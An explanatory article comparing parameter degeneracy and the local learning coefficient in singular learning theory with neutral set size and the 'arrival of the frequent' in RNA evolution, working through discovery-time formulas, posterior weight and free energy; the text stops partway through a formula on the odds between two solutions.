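# Parameter degeneracy in singular learning theory compared with neutral set size in evolution

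## What are neutral sets and degenerate parameter regions?

In evolutionary biology, a neutral set is all the genetic sequences that produce the same trait. In the mathematics of machine learning, a degenerate region is a part of a model's parameter space where the parameters can change with little or no change in the model's error on its training data. Both ideas involve many-to-one maps, from sequences to traits and from parameter settings to behaviours. They also support similar-sounding results. Biologists have found that evolution tends to arrive at traits with large neutral sets, sometimes even when a fitter trait is available. In singular learning theory, a branch of statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe, the more degenerate of two equally good regions receives more of the probability. Several writers have suggested that the two results reflect a common principle. Whether they do depends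 largely on the difference between how much of the space a solution occupies and how often a search arrives at it.

### Genotypes, phenotypes and the folding of RNA

A genotype is the genetic sequence of an organism or a molecule, and a phenotype is the structure or trait that the sequence produces. The genotype-phenotype map is the rule that connects them. In *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, a review of the field, Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026) note that biologists can define such a map at any scale, for example from a molecule's sequence to its folded shape or from a set of genes to a body plan. Mutations change the genotype, while selection acts on the phenotype through its fitness, which is roughly how well its bearers reproduce.

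RNA is the usual example because, as Schuster and Fontana explain in *Chance and Necessity in Evolution*, a single molecule has both a genotype (its sequence) and a phenotype (its fold). An RNA molecule is a chain built from four chemical letters, A, U, C and G. Some letters bind to each other (A to U, G to C, and G to U), so the chain folds back on itself. The pattern of bound pairs is the molecule's secondary structure, which computer programs can predict from the sequence.

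There are far more sequences than folds. A chain of 15 letters has 4^15 possible sequences, or about 1.07 billion. In *Epistasis can lead to fragmented neutral spaces and contingency in evolution*, Schaper, Johnston and Louis (2011) ran every sequence through a folding program and found 431 folds, excluding the trivial one with no pairs. The sequences were spread unevenly, with 86 of the folds (a fifth) accounting for 93% of the sequences that fold at all.

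The neutral set of a phenotype p contains N_p genotypes. Dividing N_p by N_G, the number of all genotypes, gives the phenotype frequency, F_p = N_p / N_G. Schaper and Louis (2014) use this notation in *The arrival of the frequent*. Neutral sets can be very large, and one RNA fold in their study has a neutral set of 460,557,583 sequences.

### Neutral sets and neutral networks

Two members of a neutral set may differ at one letter or at nearly all of them. Mutations mostly change one letter at a time, so a lineage may be unable to get from one member to another without losing the phenotype on the way. A neutral network is a group of genotypes with the same phenotype in which a chain of single mutations connects any two members without leaving the group. Schuster and Fontana describe it as a game on two boards. The player moves a stone on the genotype board, and a hidden mechanism turns each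 move into a move on the phenotype board, where the payoff lies. A neutral network is the set of squares the player can reach on the genotype board while the stone on the phenotype board stays still.

A neutral set often consists of several such networks. Van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen give a small example in *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness*. Their target fold has 18 letters, with six pairs and six unpaired letters. Each pair can be any of six combinations (GC, GU, AU, CG, UG, UA) and each unpaired letter any of four. About 200 million sequences (6^6 × 4^6) could therefore form the right pairs in principle. A single mutation can turn GC into GU, or GU into AU, but turning GC into CG takes two mutations, and the intermediate, CC or GG, does not bind. Each pair is therefore confined to one of two classes, and the compatible sequences fall into 2^6 = 64 groups with no single-mutation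 path between them.

Van Nimwegen and colleagues examined in full one of the 64 groups, which by the same arithmetic holds about three million compatible sequences. Most of these fold into some other structure, and those that take the target fold form two separate networks, of 51,028 and 5,169 sequences. A population on the smaller network cannot reach the larger one by single mutations without passing through a different fold. Schaper and colleagues found that such fragmentation is common at length 15, where the neutral sets of the 431 folds break into 12,526 linked pieces, about 29 per fold. (They call the whole set a "neutral network" and each piece a "neutral component", but usage varies between papers.) N_p can therefore greatly overstate the number of sequences that a population can reach by single mutations while keeping its fold.

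A related quantity is mutational robustness, the share of single mutations that leave the phenotype unchanged. An 18-letter sequence has 54 single-letter variants. In the larger of the two networks, an average of 12 of these variants keep the fold, a robustness of about 22%. The number ranges from 1 to 24 across sequences.

### Parameters, loss and posterior probability

A neural network uses adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn inputs into outputs. The training loss measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, averaged over the training examples. Engineers usually lower it with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which reaches one setting of the parameters by repeatedly taking a small random batch of examples, computing which direction in parameter space reduces the loss on that batch, and moving the parameters slightly in that direction.

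Bayesian statistics assigns a probability to every parameter setting. The prior is the probability before seeing any data, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. *Fitness and Overfitness* (Rappeport and Nitzan, 2025) uses the form of Bayes' rule in which the posterior of a hypothesis is proportional to its prior times its likelihood, the probability of the observed data under that hypothesis. For a network with parameters θ, a prior density p(θ) and n training examples, the posterior density is proportional to p(θ)·exp(−n·L(θ)), where the loss L is the average negative log-likelihood. The posterior weight of a region is the integral of that expression over the region. A region can therefore gain weight by fitting the data better or by containing more parameter settings that fit.

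Rappeport and Nitzan are interested in evolution, and they build on a known identity between Bayesian updating and the replicator equation, a simple model of selection. In that equation, the next generation's frequency of each type is proportional to its present frequency times its fitness. Replacing frequency with probability and fitness with likelihood gives the formula for Bayesian updating. Neutral sets would enter through the starting frequencies. If a population began with every genotype equally common, phenotype p would start with a share F_p, and selection would multiply that share by fitness, just as Bayesian updating multiplies prior volume by likelihood. No real population begins that way. There are nearly 69 billion RNA sequences of length 18 alone, and a population contains only a few of them and has to wait for mutations to supply the rest. The model leaves out mutation, so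 the identity covers selection among types that are already present but not how new types appear.

### Why many parameter settings compute one function

The parameter-function map assigns to each parameter setting the function that the network computes with it. A parameter symmetry, as *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) defines it, is a rule for changing the parameters that leaves the output the same for every possible input. The simplest cases need only one hidden layer of neurons, whose output is

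f(x) = Σ_j a_j σ(w_j·x + b_j).

Neuron j multiplies the input x by its incoming weights w_j, adds a bias b_j, applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, and adds the result, multiplied by its outgoing weight a_j, to the output.

Swapping two neurons, together with all their weights, only reorders the sum. A layer of d neurons has d! orderings, so ten neurons give 3,628,800 parameter settings for the same function. Rescaling works when σ is the common ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number does not change the output. According to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026), this gives each hidden neuron one free scaling factor, but rescaling fails for other common choices of σ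 such as the sigmoid and tanh. In the layer formula, which *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) also uses, a neuron is unused if a_j is zero, so w_j and b_j can take any values without changing the output.

Swaps produce separate copies of a solution without enlarging any one copy. Nearly every function that a given architecture can compute allows both swaps and rescalings, so they give little reason to expect one function over another. Unused units do give such a reason, because they exist only where a function needs fewer neurons than the layer has. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons and 50 inputs, and a function needs only 60 of the neurons. If the outgoing weights of the other 40 are zero, their 40 × 51 = 2,040 incoming weights and biases can take any value without changing the function.

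*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a review, also describes "hidden" symmetries of ReLU networks that are neither swaps nor rescalings. For some architectures, however, a part of parameter space with non-zero, though possibly small, volume has no hidden symmetries. Degeneracy in learning theory is broader than symmetry. It covers any freedom to move the parameters near a solution with little or no change in the loss, whether or not an exact symmetry is the cause. Singular learning theory measures this freedom with the local learning coefficient, which is lower for more degenerate solutions.

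### The other meaning of "degeneracy"

Many biologists use "degeneracy" in a different sense. *The Role of Computation in Complex Regulatory Networks* quotes the standard definition, which is the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function. Two different metabolic pathways that can each make up for the loss of the other are degenerate in this sense, while two identical copies of one gene are only redundant. *Degenerate neutrality creates evolvable fitness landscapes* (2009) relies on this distinction when it reports that degeneracy can make a system highly evolvable, meaning able to produce useful new variants.

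This is a claim about the parts inside one system, while degeneracy in learning theory is a property of a place in parameter space. A network might contain two different circuits for the same task and still be in a region where its parameters can change little without affecting the loss. Van Nimwegen and colleagues use "degeneracy" to mean that genotype-phenotype maps are many-to-one, which is much closer to the learning theorists' usage.

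### The correspondence and where it came from

| Evolution | Learning | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Genotype | Parameters | Sequences are discrete and countable; parameters vary continuously |
| Phenotype | Function | RNA folds form a finite list; functions shade into one another |
| Fitness | Training loss, with the sign reversed | Fitness decides who reproduces in a population; loss scores one model |
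| Mutation | Training update | Mutation is blind and selection comes afterwards; a gradient step already points downhill |
| Neutral set | Low-loss region | Genotypes in a neutral set share one phenotype; settings in a low-loss region may compute different functions |
| Mutational robustness | Degeneracy near a solution | One is a share of single steps; the other concerns how volume shrinks |

The strict counterpart of a neutral set is the set of all parameter settings that compute the same function. A low-loss region is more like the set of all genotypes with the same fitness, since two networks can agree on every training example and differ on other inputs.

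The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank has drawn the comparison in the most detail. His *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability* (2026) treats regulatory connections between genes as parameters, selective history as training data and new environments as test data. Very large neural networks often generalise well, performing well on inputs they were not trained on. Frank infers from this that organisms with more complex gene regulation should also generalise better, yeast better than bacteria and multicellular life better than yeast. The article offers no new data for this prediction and does not discuss singular learning theory. It assumes that simple solutions fill larger regions of parameter space and that learning is more likely to find large regions than small ones. The second assumption is contested, because a large region can still be hard to reach from where a search begins.

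Online writers have made the link to degeneracy more directly. Dellago's short note *The Red Queen's Race in Weight Space* states that "Degeneracy in ML ≈ mutational robustness in biology" and calls the point straightforward. Dellago distinguishes this from evolvability, which concerns how near a solution lies to good solutions for a changed task, whereas degeneracy concerns a single fixed task. The match is only approximate, however. Robustness is not the same as neutral set size, and in the maps that Srivastava and colleagues review, robustness grows only with the logarithm of phenotype frequency.

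A 2026 forum post went further and presented neutral networks as the main parallel between evolution and deep learning. *Fruit of Preterition*, a set of online notes, gives the most explicit mathematical version. It identifies neutrality with the number of directions in which a small change to the genome has no first-order effect on the phenotype, and equates this with what the learning coefficient counts. This seems to oversimplify. For example, one model might have a single parameter w and output w², while another model's output doesn't depend on w. At w = 0, neither output has a first-order response to w, so the count is the same for both. But a larger change in w alters only the first output, and the learning coefficient reflects this difference.

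### Two claims and a question about training

The biological claim, which Schaper and Louis named the arrival of the frequent, is that phenotypes with a larger F_p tend to appear sooner. In their RNA simulations, such a phenotype could take over a population because a much fitter one, which mutation could in principle have produced, did not appear in time. The statistical claim is that among regions of parameter space that fit the data equally well, those with a lower local learning coefficient hold more of the posterior once there is enough data.

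The first claim is about waiting times in a search that may never settle into a steady state. The second is about the share of probability that each region holds, regardless of how a search would reach it. Neither describes gradient training exactly. SGD moves downhill from a starting point, with some noise, and then stops. Its steps are not blind mutations, and nothing guarantees that it visits regions in proportion to their posterior weight. Many networks with different behaviour on new inputs can share the same low training loss, so it would be useful to know whether training tends to end in the larger regions. If it does, a region's volume would help predict which behaviour a network acquires. Volume would be a much weaker guide if training mostly ends wherever the slope from its starting point leads.

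## Why does evolution find phenotypes with large neutral sets more often?

A phenotype cannot spread through a population until a mutation has produced it. Random mutations produce phenotypes with large neutral sets far more often than those with small ones, so phenotypes with large neutral sets make up most of the variation that selection can act on. Schaper and Louis used this observation to derive a formula for how long a given phenotype takes to appear in a population, and tested it on simulated populations.

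### How long a population waits for a new phenotype

They used the Wright-Fisher model, a standard simplification in population genetics. The population has a fixed number N of individuals, each with a sequence of L letters. Fitter individuals are more likely to become parents of the next generation, and each letter of an offspring's sequence mutates with a small probability μ.

Suppose that every individual has phenotype q, and the question is when phenotype p will first appear. An offspring carries a mutation with a probability of about Lμ, as long as Lμ is so small that double mutations are negligible. The N offspring of one generation therefore carry about NLμ mutations between them. The local frequency φ_pq is the chance that one such mutation changes q into p, averaged over all genotypes in the neutral set of q. Multiplying the number of mutations by this chance gives the expected number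 of new p mutants per generation:

N L μ φ_pq

If these mutants arrive independently of one another, the chance that none has appeared after T generations is exp(−N L μ φ_pq T). It falls to one half at the median discovery time,

T_p = log 2 / (N L μ φ_pq),

where log is the natural logarithm. Take a population of 10,000 individuals with 20-letter sequences and a mutation rate of 10^-4 per letter, which produces 20 mutations per generation. A phenotype with a local frequency of one in a thousand has a median discovery time of 35 generations. For a phenotype with a local frequency of one in a hundred million, the median is about 3.5 million generations.

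If a map assigns phenotypes to sequences at random, the neighbours of any genotype are a random sample of all genotypes, and a fraction of about F_p have phenotype p. So φ_pq ≈ F_p, and the discovery time is proportional to 1/F_p. A phenotype whose neutral set is a thousand times larger than another's therefore appears about a thousand times sooner.

In real maps, a genotype's neighbours often share its phenotype, so the maps are not random. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* (Dingle, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2021) gives the approximation φ_pq ≈ (1 − ρ_q) F_p, where ρ_q is the mutational robustness of q. Mutations that change the phenotype from q produce each other phenotype p roughly in proportion to its frequency, F_p. The factor 1 − ρ_q is the same for every p, so it slows all discoveries equally without changing their order.

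### High and low mutation supply

The formula works best when mutations are plentiful. If NLμ is much larger than 1, many mutants appear in every generation and the population spreads over many genotypes, a state geneticists call polymorphic. The population's mutations then sample the genotypes around much of the neutral set, as the averaging in φ_pq assumes.

If NLμ is much smaller than 1, nearly all individuals share one genotype (the population is monomorphic), and mutation can reach only the neighbours of that genotype. The population moves when a neutral mutant happens to take over by chance, a process known as genetic drift. Neutral mutants appear NLμρ_q times per generation and each has a chance of 1/N of taking over. The N cancels, so the population moves once every 1/(Lμρ_q) generations, however large it is. After each move, the new genotype has on average (K − 1)Lφ_pq neighbours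 with phenotype p, where K is the size of the alphabet (four for RNA). For a rare phenotype this number is far below one, and the population has to move many times before p comes within reach. The median discovery time becomes

T_p = log 2 / ((K − 1) L² μ ρ_q φ_pq).

Population size no longer appears in the formula, because extra copies of the same genotype have the same neighbours. But if a population has far fewer individuals than its sequences have letters, it moves to another genotype before mutation has produced all the neighbours of the current one, and the first formula applies again. In every regime, the discovery time is inversely proportional to φ_pq.

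Schaper and Louis first checked this on an artificial map that assigned about 16.8 million sequences at random to 58 phenotypes, with frequencies spanning about five orders of magnitude. They simulated a population of 1,000 individuals for up to 70 billion generations at several mutation rates. The discovery times matched the formulas in both regimes. Between the two regimes, Schaper and Louis had to fit one factor, which multiplies N.

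### Simulations with 20-letter RNA

RNA is a harder test because similar sequences tend to have similar neighbours, which the formulas ignore. Schaper and Louis folded all 4^20 sequences of 20 letters, about 1.1 trillion, and found 11,219 structures. They then started a population of 100 individuals on the third most common structure and made it the fittest so that the population would stay there. They recorded when each of the other structures first appeared. The mutation rate was 10^-5 per letter, or one new mutation in the whole population every 50 generations.

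The most frequent alternative folds appeared after about 1,000 generations. Single mutations from the starting fold can lead to 8,638 other folds, and over 42% of these had not appeared after 2 billion generations. Schaper and Louis estimate that finding every one would take more than 10^13 generations, so discovery times range over ten orders of magnitude. The estimate follows from the size of the neutral set, because the starting fold has about 460 million sequences with 60 single-letter variants each. That makes nearly 28 billion possible mutations, and the rarest accessible folds may result from only one of them.

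The population found new folds more slowly than the theory predicted. The fitted factor implies that it explored as if it had about seven independent members instead of 100. Schaper and Louis attribute this to the similarity between neighbouring sequences, so that a single move only slightly changes the set of accessible folds. The same factor worked for all of the folds. Folds with nearly the same φ_pq still differed about tenfold in discovery time, but this scatter is small compared with a range of ten orders of magnitude.

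Searching for longer may not add many new phenotypes if the genotype-phenotype map is biased. In the doctoral thesis *On the significance of neutral spaces in adaptive evolution*, Schaper (2012) calculated how many different phenotypes a population produces over time. The number grows in proportion to search time if the map is unbiased, but may grow only with the logarithm of search time if it is biased, so that each tenfold increase in time adds about the same number of new phenotypes.

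### When a fitter phenotype arrives too late

In those simulations no alternative was fitter than the starting fold. Schaper and Louis also tested whether discovery times matter under selection, using two target folds of 12-letter RNA. A population of 1,000 began on a neutral network of 1,932 sequences, from which single mutations led to both targets. The frequent target had a local frequency of 0.067 and the rare one 0.0015, a ratio of about 45 to 1. The frequent target had a selective advantage of 0.002 over the starting fold, meaning 0.2% more offspring on average. The rare target's advantage was equal or larger, depending on the run. No single mutation connected the two targets, so a population that settled on one could not easily move to the other.

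The frequent fold was much more likely to take over the population, even when the rare fold was much fitter. This effect is called the "arrival of the frequent". Raising the mutation rate made the rare fold more likely to appear at some point, but the frequent fold still appeared earlier and more often.

A rough calculation shows how fitness and frequency trade off. A single mutant usually dies out by chance, even if it is fitter. By the standard formula, a mutant with an advantage of 0.002 takes over a population of 1,000 about 0.4% of the time, and one with ten times that advantage does so about 3.9% of the time. If the two folds appeared at constant average rates, the odds of taking over first would be 0.067 × 0.4% against 0.0015 × 3.9%. The fitter fold would win in only about 18% of cases, even with a tenfold advantage. It would need about 50 times its rival's advantage to have an even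 chance.

Martin, Schaper and colleagues (2024) report in *Non-Poissonian Bursts in the Arrival of Phenotypic Variation* that a larger selective advantage helps a new phenotype less than it would if phenotypes arrived at a constant rate. When mutations are scarce, a phenotype can appear only while the population is on a "portal genotype", one that has the phenotype among its neighbours. The phenotype arises repeatedly while the population stays there, then may not arise again for a long time. For 1,000 individuals and 12-letter sequences, a burst contains about 78 copies of each neighbour in the simplest version of the model. A phenotype with even a modest advantage is therefore likely to take over during its first burst, so a larger advantage adds little. When Martin and colleagues raised the advantage about a hundredfold, the average time until the new phenotype took over fell by a factor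 of 62 in a model with constant rates, but by only 2.6 on the actual RNA map. The outcome depends mainly on which portal genotype the population reaches first, and this favours the frequent phenotype.

These contests end when one phenotype takes over. A population could in principle find the better phenotype later, but Schaper and Louis point out that environments also change. If the environment changes again before the population would typically find a phenotype, that phenotype may lose its advantage without ever having appeared.

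### Where local and global frequency disagree

The approximation φ_pq ≈ F_p can fail completely. Of the 11,219 folds of 20-letter RNA, 2,580 cannot arise by any single mutation from the starting fold that Schaper and Louis studied. Some of these folds have large neutral sets, so their φ_pq is zero although their F_p is large. The constraints on base pairing, which also break neutral sets into separate networks, can cause this.

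Almost none of these folds appeared in the simulations. The exceptions were four of the most frequent, which appeared once the population had had time to produce double mutations (about one every 250,000 generations). Many folds did not appear, although others with a similar or much lower F_p did. φ_pq is therefore the right quantity for predicting what a particular population will find next, and F_p is a first estimate of it.

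One relation between the two frequencies is exact, however, provided that all single-letter mutations are equally likely. Any mutation from q to p can also happen in reverse, so the number of mutational links between the two neutral sets is the same from either side. All genotypes have the same number of neighbours, so

N_q φ_pq = N_p φ_qp.

If p has a neutral set a thousand times larger than q's, a mutation of a q genotype is a thousand times more likely to give p than a mutation of a p genotype is to give q. The sizes of the neutral sets determine this ratio, but not the number of links between the two phenotypes. With few links, both changes will be slow, and two phenotypes with large neutral sets can have no links at all.

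Other work has tried to predict local frequencies from the phenotypes themselves. Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues (2025), in *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, use an upper limit on the chance that phenotype x mutates into phenotype y:

P(x→y) ≤ 2^(−a·K(y|x) − b)

Here K(y|x) estimates how much extra information is needed to describe y given x, and a and b are constants. A likely mutation must therefore lead to a phenotype that is simple or similar to the starting one. They tested the limit on five models, including models of gene regulation and seal tooth shape. The expected pattern appeared in all of them except perhaps a simplified protein model, but the limit rarely passed all three of their tests of predictive accuracy. Since it is only an upper limit, it cannot be used to identify the similar or simple phenotypes that mutation never produces.

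### What happens after discovery

After a population has found a phenotype, mutation still affects which genotypes with that phenotype become common. Van Nimwegen and colleagues showed that a population with a high mutation supply gathers in the best-connected parts of its neutral network instead of spreading evenly over it. Individuals whose genotypes have many neutral neighbours lose fewer offspring to harmful mutations, so their descendants accumulate.

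The final distribution has a simple form. Let P_s be the share of the population at genotype s, and let ⟨d⟩ be the average number of neutral neighbours per individual. If mutants that leave the network contribute almost nothing to later generations, the shares settle where

⟨d⟩ P_s = Σ_t P_t,

with the sum running over the neutral neighbours t of s. In the language of linear algebra, the shares form the principal eigenvector of the network's adjacency matrix (the table of which genotypes are neighbours), and ⟨d⟩ is its largest eigenvalue. Neither depends on the mutation rate or on the size of the fitness advantage.

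Van Nimwegen and colleagues tested this on the larger of the two RNA networks described earlier. The theory predicts that individuals in an evolved population have 15.7 neutral neighbours on average, against 12.0 for an even spread over the network. Simulated populations of 10,000 converged to the predicted value whether they started from a sequence with 24 neutral neighbours or from one with 5. Their robustness was about 29%, compared with 22% for an even spread. The full effect required the product of population size and mutation rate to be about 500. When the product was below 1, the gain in robustness disappeared, because such a population has essentially one genotype at a time and, as it drifts over the network, spends equal time at every genotype in the long run.

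Robustness can also decide a competition between two phenotypes. A phenotype's long-term growth depends on its replication rate multiplied by the share of offspring that keep the phenotype. Suppose one type replicates 1.5 times as fast as another, but 80% of its mutations are harmful, compared with 40% for the slower type. If 10% of offspring carry a mutation, the faster type grows at 1.5 × 0.92 = 1.38 and the slower one at 0.96. If 80% of offspring carry a mutation, the rates are 0.54 and 0.68, and the slower type wins.

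Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001), in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, observed this reversal in self-copying computer programs and named it "survival of the flattest". They evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the program that evolved at the lower rate copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. When the two programs in each of these 12 pairs competed at a range of mutation rates, the slower one always won once the rate was high enough.

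Living systems can behave in the same way. The review *On the possible role of robustness in the evolution of infectious diseases* describes an experiment with viroids, small RNA molecules that infect plants. A fast-replicating viroid with low robustness outcompeted a slower, more robust one under ordinary conditions, but the more robust viroid won when the experimenters exposed the infected plants to mutation-causing ultraviolet light.

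Common phenotypes are usually more robust as well, so survival of the flattest and the arrival of the frequent both work against phenotypes with small neutral sets, but at different stages. Survival of the flattest acts when both types are present and leads to a steady balance between mutation and selection, which free fitness can describe. The arrival of the frequent happens because one type is absent. Schaper and Louis saw both effects in their 12-letter contest. At high mutation rates the rare fold appeared regularly, but where its fitness advantage was small, it had more trouble taking over because it was less robust.

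### Evidence from natural RNA

If discovery limits evolution this strongly, the molecules in living cells should mostly have common folds. In *The Ascent of the Abundant*, Cowperthwaite, Economo and colleagues (2008) had already proposed that evolution is biased towards abundant RNA shapes even when they are not the best ones. They could not count the neutral sets of long natural molecules directly, so they used a statistic based on how much of a molecule forms unbroken paired stretches, which tracked abundance closely in short RNAs. By this measure, natural RNAs appeared to have abundant shapes.

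Dingle, Ghaddar and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They took natural RNA sequences that do not code for proteins, at six lengths from 40 to 126 letters, from the RNAcentral database. They used a program to predict each sequence's fold, then grouped the folds into broad shapes that ignore small details, so that shapes would recur often enough to count. They did the same with one to five million random sequences of each length.

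The natural sequences had 225 shapes across the six lengths, and the random sequences included 224 of them. A shape's frequency in the random sample also predicted its frequency in nature, over several orders of magnitude. The correlation between the logarithms of the two frequencies was between 0.86 and 0.95, depending on length. The shape that includes transfer RNA was a clear exception, as it was more common in the database than predicted. Dingle and colleagues suggest this is because researchers have studied transfer RNA so intensively.

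They conclude that bias in the map, not natural selection, is the ultimate cause of the pattern. The agreement is impressive, but this conclusion is stronger than the data require. The same program folded both sets of sequences, so any systematic error in it would make the two sets look more alike. This is less of a concern because a check against a second database, whose structures were inferred by comparing related sequences, gave similar results. The absence of rare shapes is weaker evidence than it seems. At length 126, the database holds only 14,318 sequences, which cover 68 of about 10^12 possible shapes. A random sample of that many sequences would also miss nearly all the rare shapes.

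Neutral drift could also explain the match in frequencies. If a molecule's broad shape matters little to its function, lineages could drift freely between shapes, and each shape's frequency would come to roughly match its share of sequences, even if no fitter shape had gone undiscovered. Dingle and colleagues suggest that once evolution has found a good enough structure, selection mostly refines the sequence rather than the structure. The data support F_p as a predictor of which shapes are common, but they are weaker evidence of how often a better shape was possible and never arose.

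### How much the bias limits adaptation

In their 2026 review, Srivastava and colleagues treat the finding as established for models of RNA evolution. They list phenotypic bias among the forces that can steer a population away from the highest fitness peak, even when a path of uphill steps leads there. They are more cautious about how much fitness the population loses as a result, because small differences in structure may have little effect on function, so the phenotypes that evolution finds easily may still be reasonably fit.

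Large neutral sets may also help a population avoid getting stuck at low fitness. Srivastava, Louis and Martin (2026), in *Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps*, assigned fitness values to phenotypes at random and asked which neutral networks would be peaks, with no fitter phenotype one mutation away. A network with e different neighbouring phenotypes is a peak only if it is fitter than all of them. The probability of this is 1/(e + 1), which is one in ten for 9 neighbouring phenotypes and one in a hundred for 99. Larger networks tend to have more neighbouring phenotypes, so a large network of low fitness usually has a fitter phenotype one mutation away. If fitness values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average fitness of a peak is (e + 1)/(e + 2), or about 0.91 with 9 neighbouring phenotypes and 0.99 with 99.

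On a very large network, the exits can be so far apart that a population wanders for an extremely long time without finding one, a situation known as an entropic trap. The review by Srivastava and colleagues cites simulations of biomorphs, branching figures that the biologist Richard Dawkins devised as a simple model of development. On average, 32% of the simulated walks were still going after a million steps, and the other 68% had stopped at a local peak.

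## Why do more degenerate parameter regions carry more posterior weight?

The learning theory result concerns shares of the posterior, not waiting times. As data accumulate, Bayesian updating removes weight from parameter settings that fit even slightly worse than the best ones, so the volume of plausible settings shrinks. This volume shrinks more slowly around a more degenerate solution, so that region's share of the posterior grows.

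### How fast the low-loss volume shrinks

Suppose that data x come from a true distribution q(x), and that a model with parameters w gives them the probability p(x|w). The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the gap between the two:

K(w) = ∫ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x|w)] dx.

It is zero if the model at w matches the truth and positive otherwise. Let V(ε) be the prior volume of the settings with K(w) ≤ ε, meaning the prior probability that they hold together. Watanabe proved that as ε approaches zero,

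V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant, λ is the learning coefficient and m is the multiplicity. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, apply the same law to a small ball around one minimum w*, counting the settings whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*. The exponent is then the local learning coefficient of that solution. When m = 1, halving ε multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), so λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify a setting that is twice as accurate.

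Simple losses show how much the exponent matters. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) uses w² and a²b² as examples, and the table adds two more. Sizes in the table are lengths for losses with one parameter and areas for losses with two, with each parameter between −1 and 1.

| K | λ | m | Size at ε = 0.0001 | Size at ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1/2 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| w⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.063 |
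| a² + b² | 1 | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.000003 |
| a²b² | 1/2 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.032 |

The condition K ≤ 0.0001 keeps w within 0.01 of zero when the loss is w², and within 0.1 when it is w⁴. The difference is larger for the two losses with two parameters. The low-loss region of a² + b² is a disc of area πε. The loss a²b² is zero wherever a or b is zero, so its low-loss region is a band around a cross, with area 4√ε (1 + ½ log 1/ε). The logarithm comes from m = 2. At ε = 0.0001, the band's area is about 700 times the disc's.

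### Calculating λ exactly

Algebra also gives the exponent. A theorem of Heisuke Hironaka guarantees that, near any zero of K, a change of coordinates can turn K into a product of powers u₁^k₁ u₂^k₂ ⋯ times a factor that is never zero. The change of coordinates also scales volume by a factor that behaves like u₁^h₁ u₂^h₂ ⋯. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) defines λ as the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/k_j, and m as the largest number of coordinates that attain this minimum at one point.

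The loss a²b² is already a product of powers of the coordinates, so it needs no substitution. Both coordinates give (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. For a² + b², substituting a = u and b = uv gives u²(1 + v²), and the area element becomes |u| du dv. Since 1 + v² is never zero, only u determines λ, which is (1 + 1)/2 = 1.

Finding such coordinates for a neural network is usually too hard. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that works for any polynomial with rational coefficients, but only in two variables. Kurumadani instead derives upper bounds for networks with one hidden layer. One example is a network with one input, one output and ten tanh neurons without biases, where the true function is zero. The bound on 2λ is the number of powers in the series for tanh (1, 3, 5, 7 and so on) that, added in order,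 make up the number of input weights, with the last power counted as a fraction if only part of it is needed. This network has 10 input weights. The first three powers add up to 9, and the remaining 1 is a seventh of the next power, 7, so 2λ is at most 3 1/7. That makes λ at most about 1.57, compared with 10 if all 20 parameters mattered independently. Kurumadani reports that the bound agrees with the known exact value when there is one input.

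### Why curvature is not enough

Researchers often describe a solution as flat or sharp based on the curvature of the loss, given by the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives. In a model with d parameters, the low-loss volume around a minimum that curves upwards in every direction is proportional to ε^(d/2) / √(det H). Every such minimum has λ = d/2, and curvature affects only the constant factor. For example, at ε = 0.0001 the low-loss interval is 0.002 wide for 100w² and 0.02 wide for w², and the ratio is still ten at any smaller ε.

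At a degenerate minimum, det H is zero, so the formula divides by zero. The second derivative at w = 0 is zero for both w⁴ and w⁶, yet λ is 1/4 for the first and 1/6 for the second. Half the number of curved directions is therefore only a lower bound on λ. In the earlier model with output w², the squared error is w⁴ if the correct output is zero, so λ is 1/4, whereas a parameter with no effect has λ = 0. Lau and colleagues criticize earlier work on these grounds for measuring flatness by log det H, which is undefined for degenerate networks.

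### From volume to free energy

With n data points, the likelihood of a setting w relative to that of a perfect one is roughly exp(−nK(w)). This factor is 0.37 when K(w) is 1/n but only 0.00005 when K(w) is 10/n, so a region's weight comes mainly from settings with K(w) of order 1/n or less. The weight is therefore roughly V(1/n), the prior volume of those settings. The sizes at ε = 0.0001 in the table correspond to 10,000 data points. For that n, the exact integral of exp(−nw²) is 0.018, close to the 0.02 in the table.

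Substituting ε = 1/n in the volume law gives a weight proportional to n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). If the best setting in the region has training loss L, the whole region also carries the factor exp(−nL). Minus the logarithm of the product is the free energy,

F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n,

with an error that stays bounded as n grows. This is Watanabe's formula, in the local form that Lau and colleagues derive. In a regular model, where different settings always give different distributions and no direction is flat, λ log n becomes (d/2) log n, and every parameter costs half of log n. With 10,000 data points, a regular model with 20 parameters pays a penalty of 92. The tanh network above also has 20 parameters, but its penalty is about 14.

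The same coefficient also describes prediction error. Levine notes that if the model can represent the truth, a Bayesian average over the posterior has an expected error of λ/n, to leading order, on new data from the same source as the training data.

### The odds between two solutions

A region's unnormalised posterior weight is exp(−F). If regions A and B have the same training loss and the same multiplicity, those terms cancel, and

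weight of A / weight of B ≈ n^(λ_B − λ_A),

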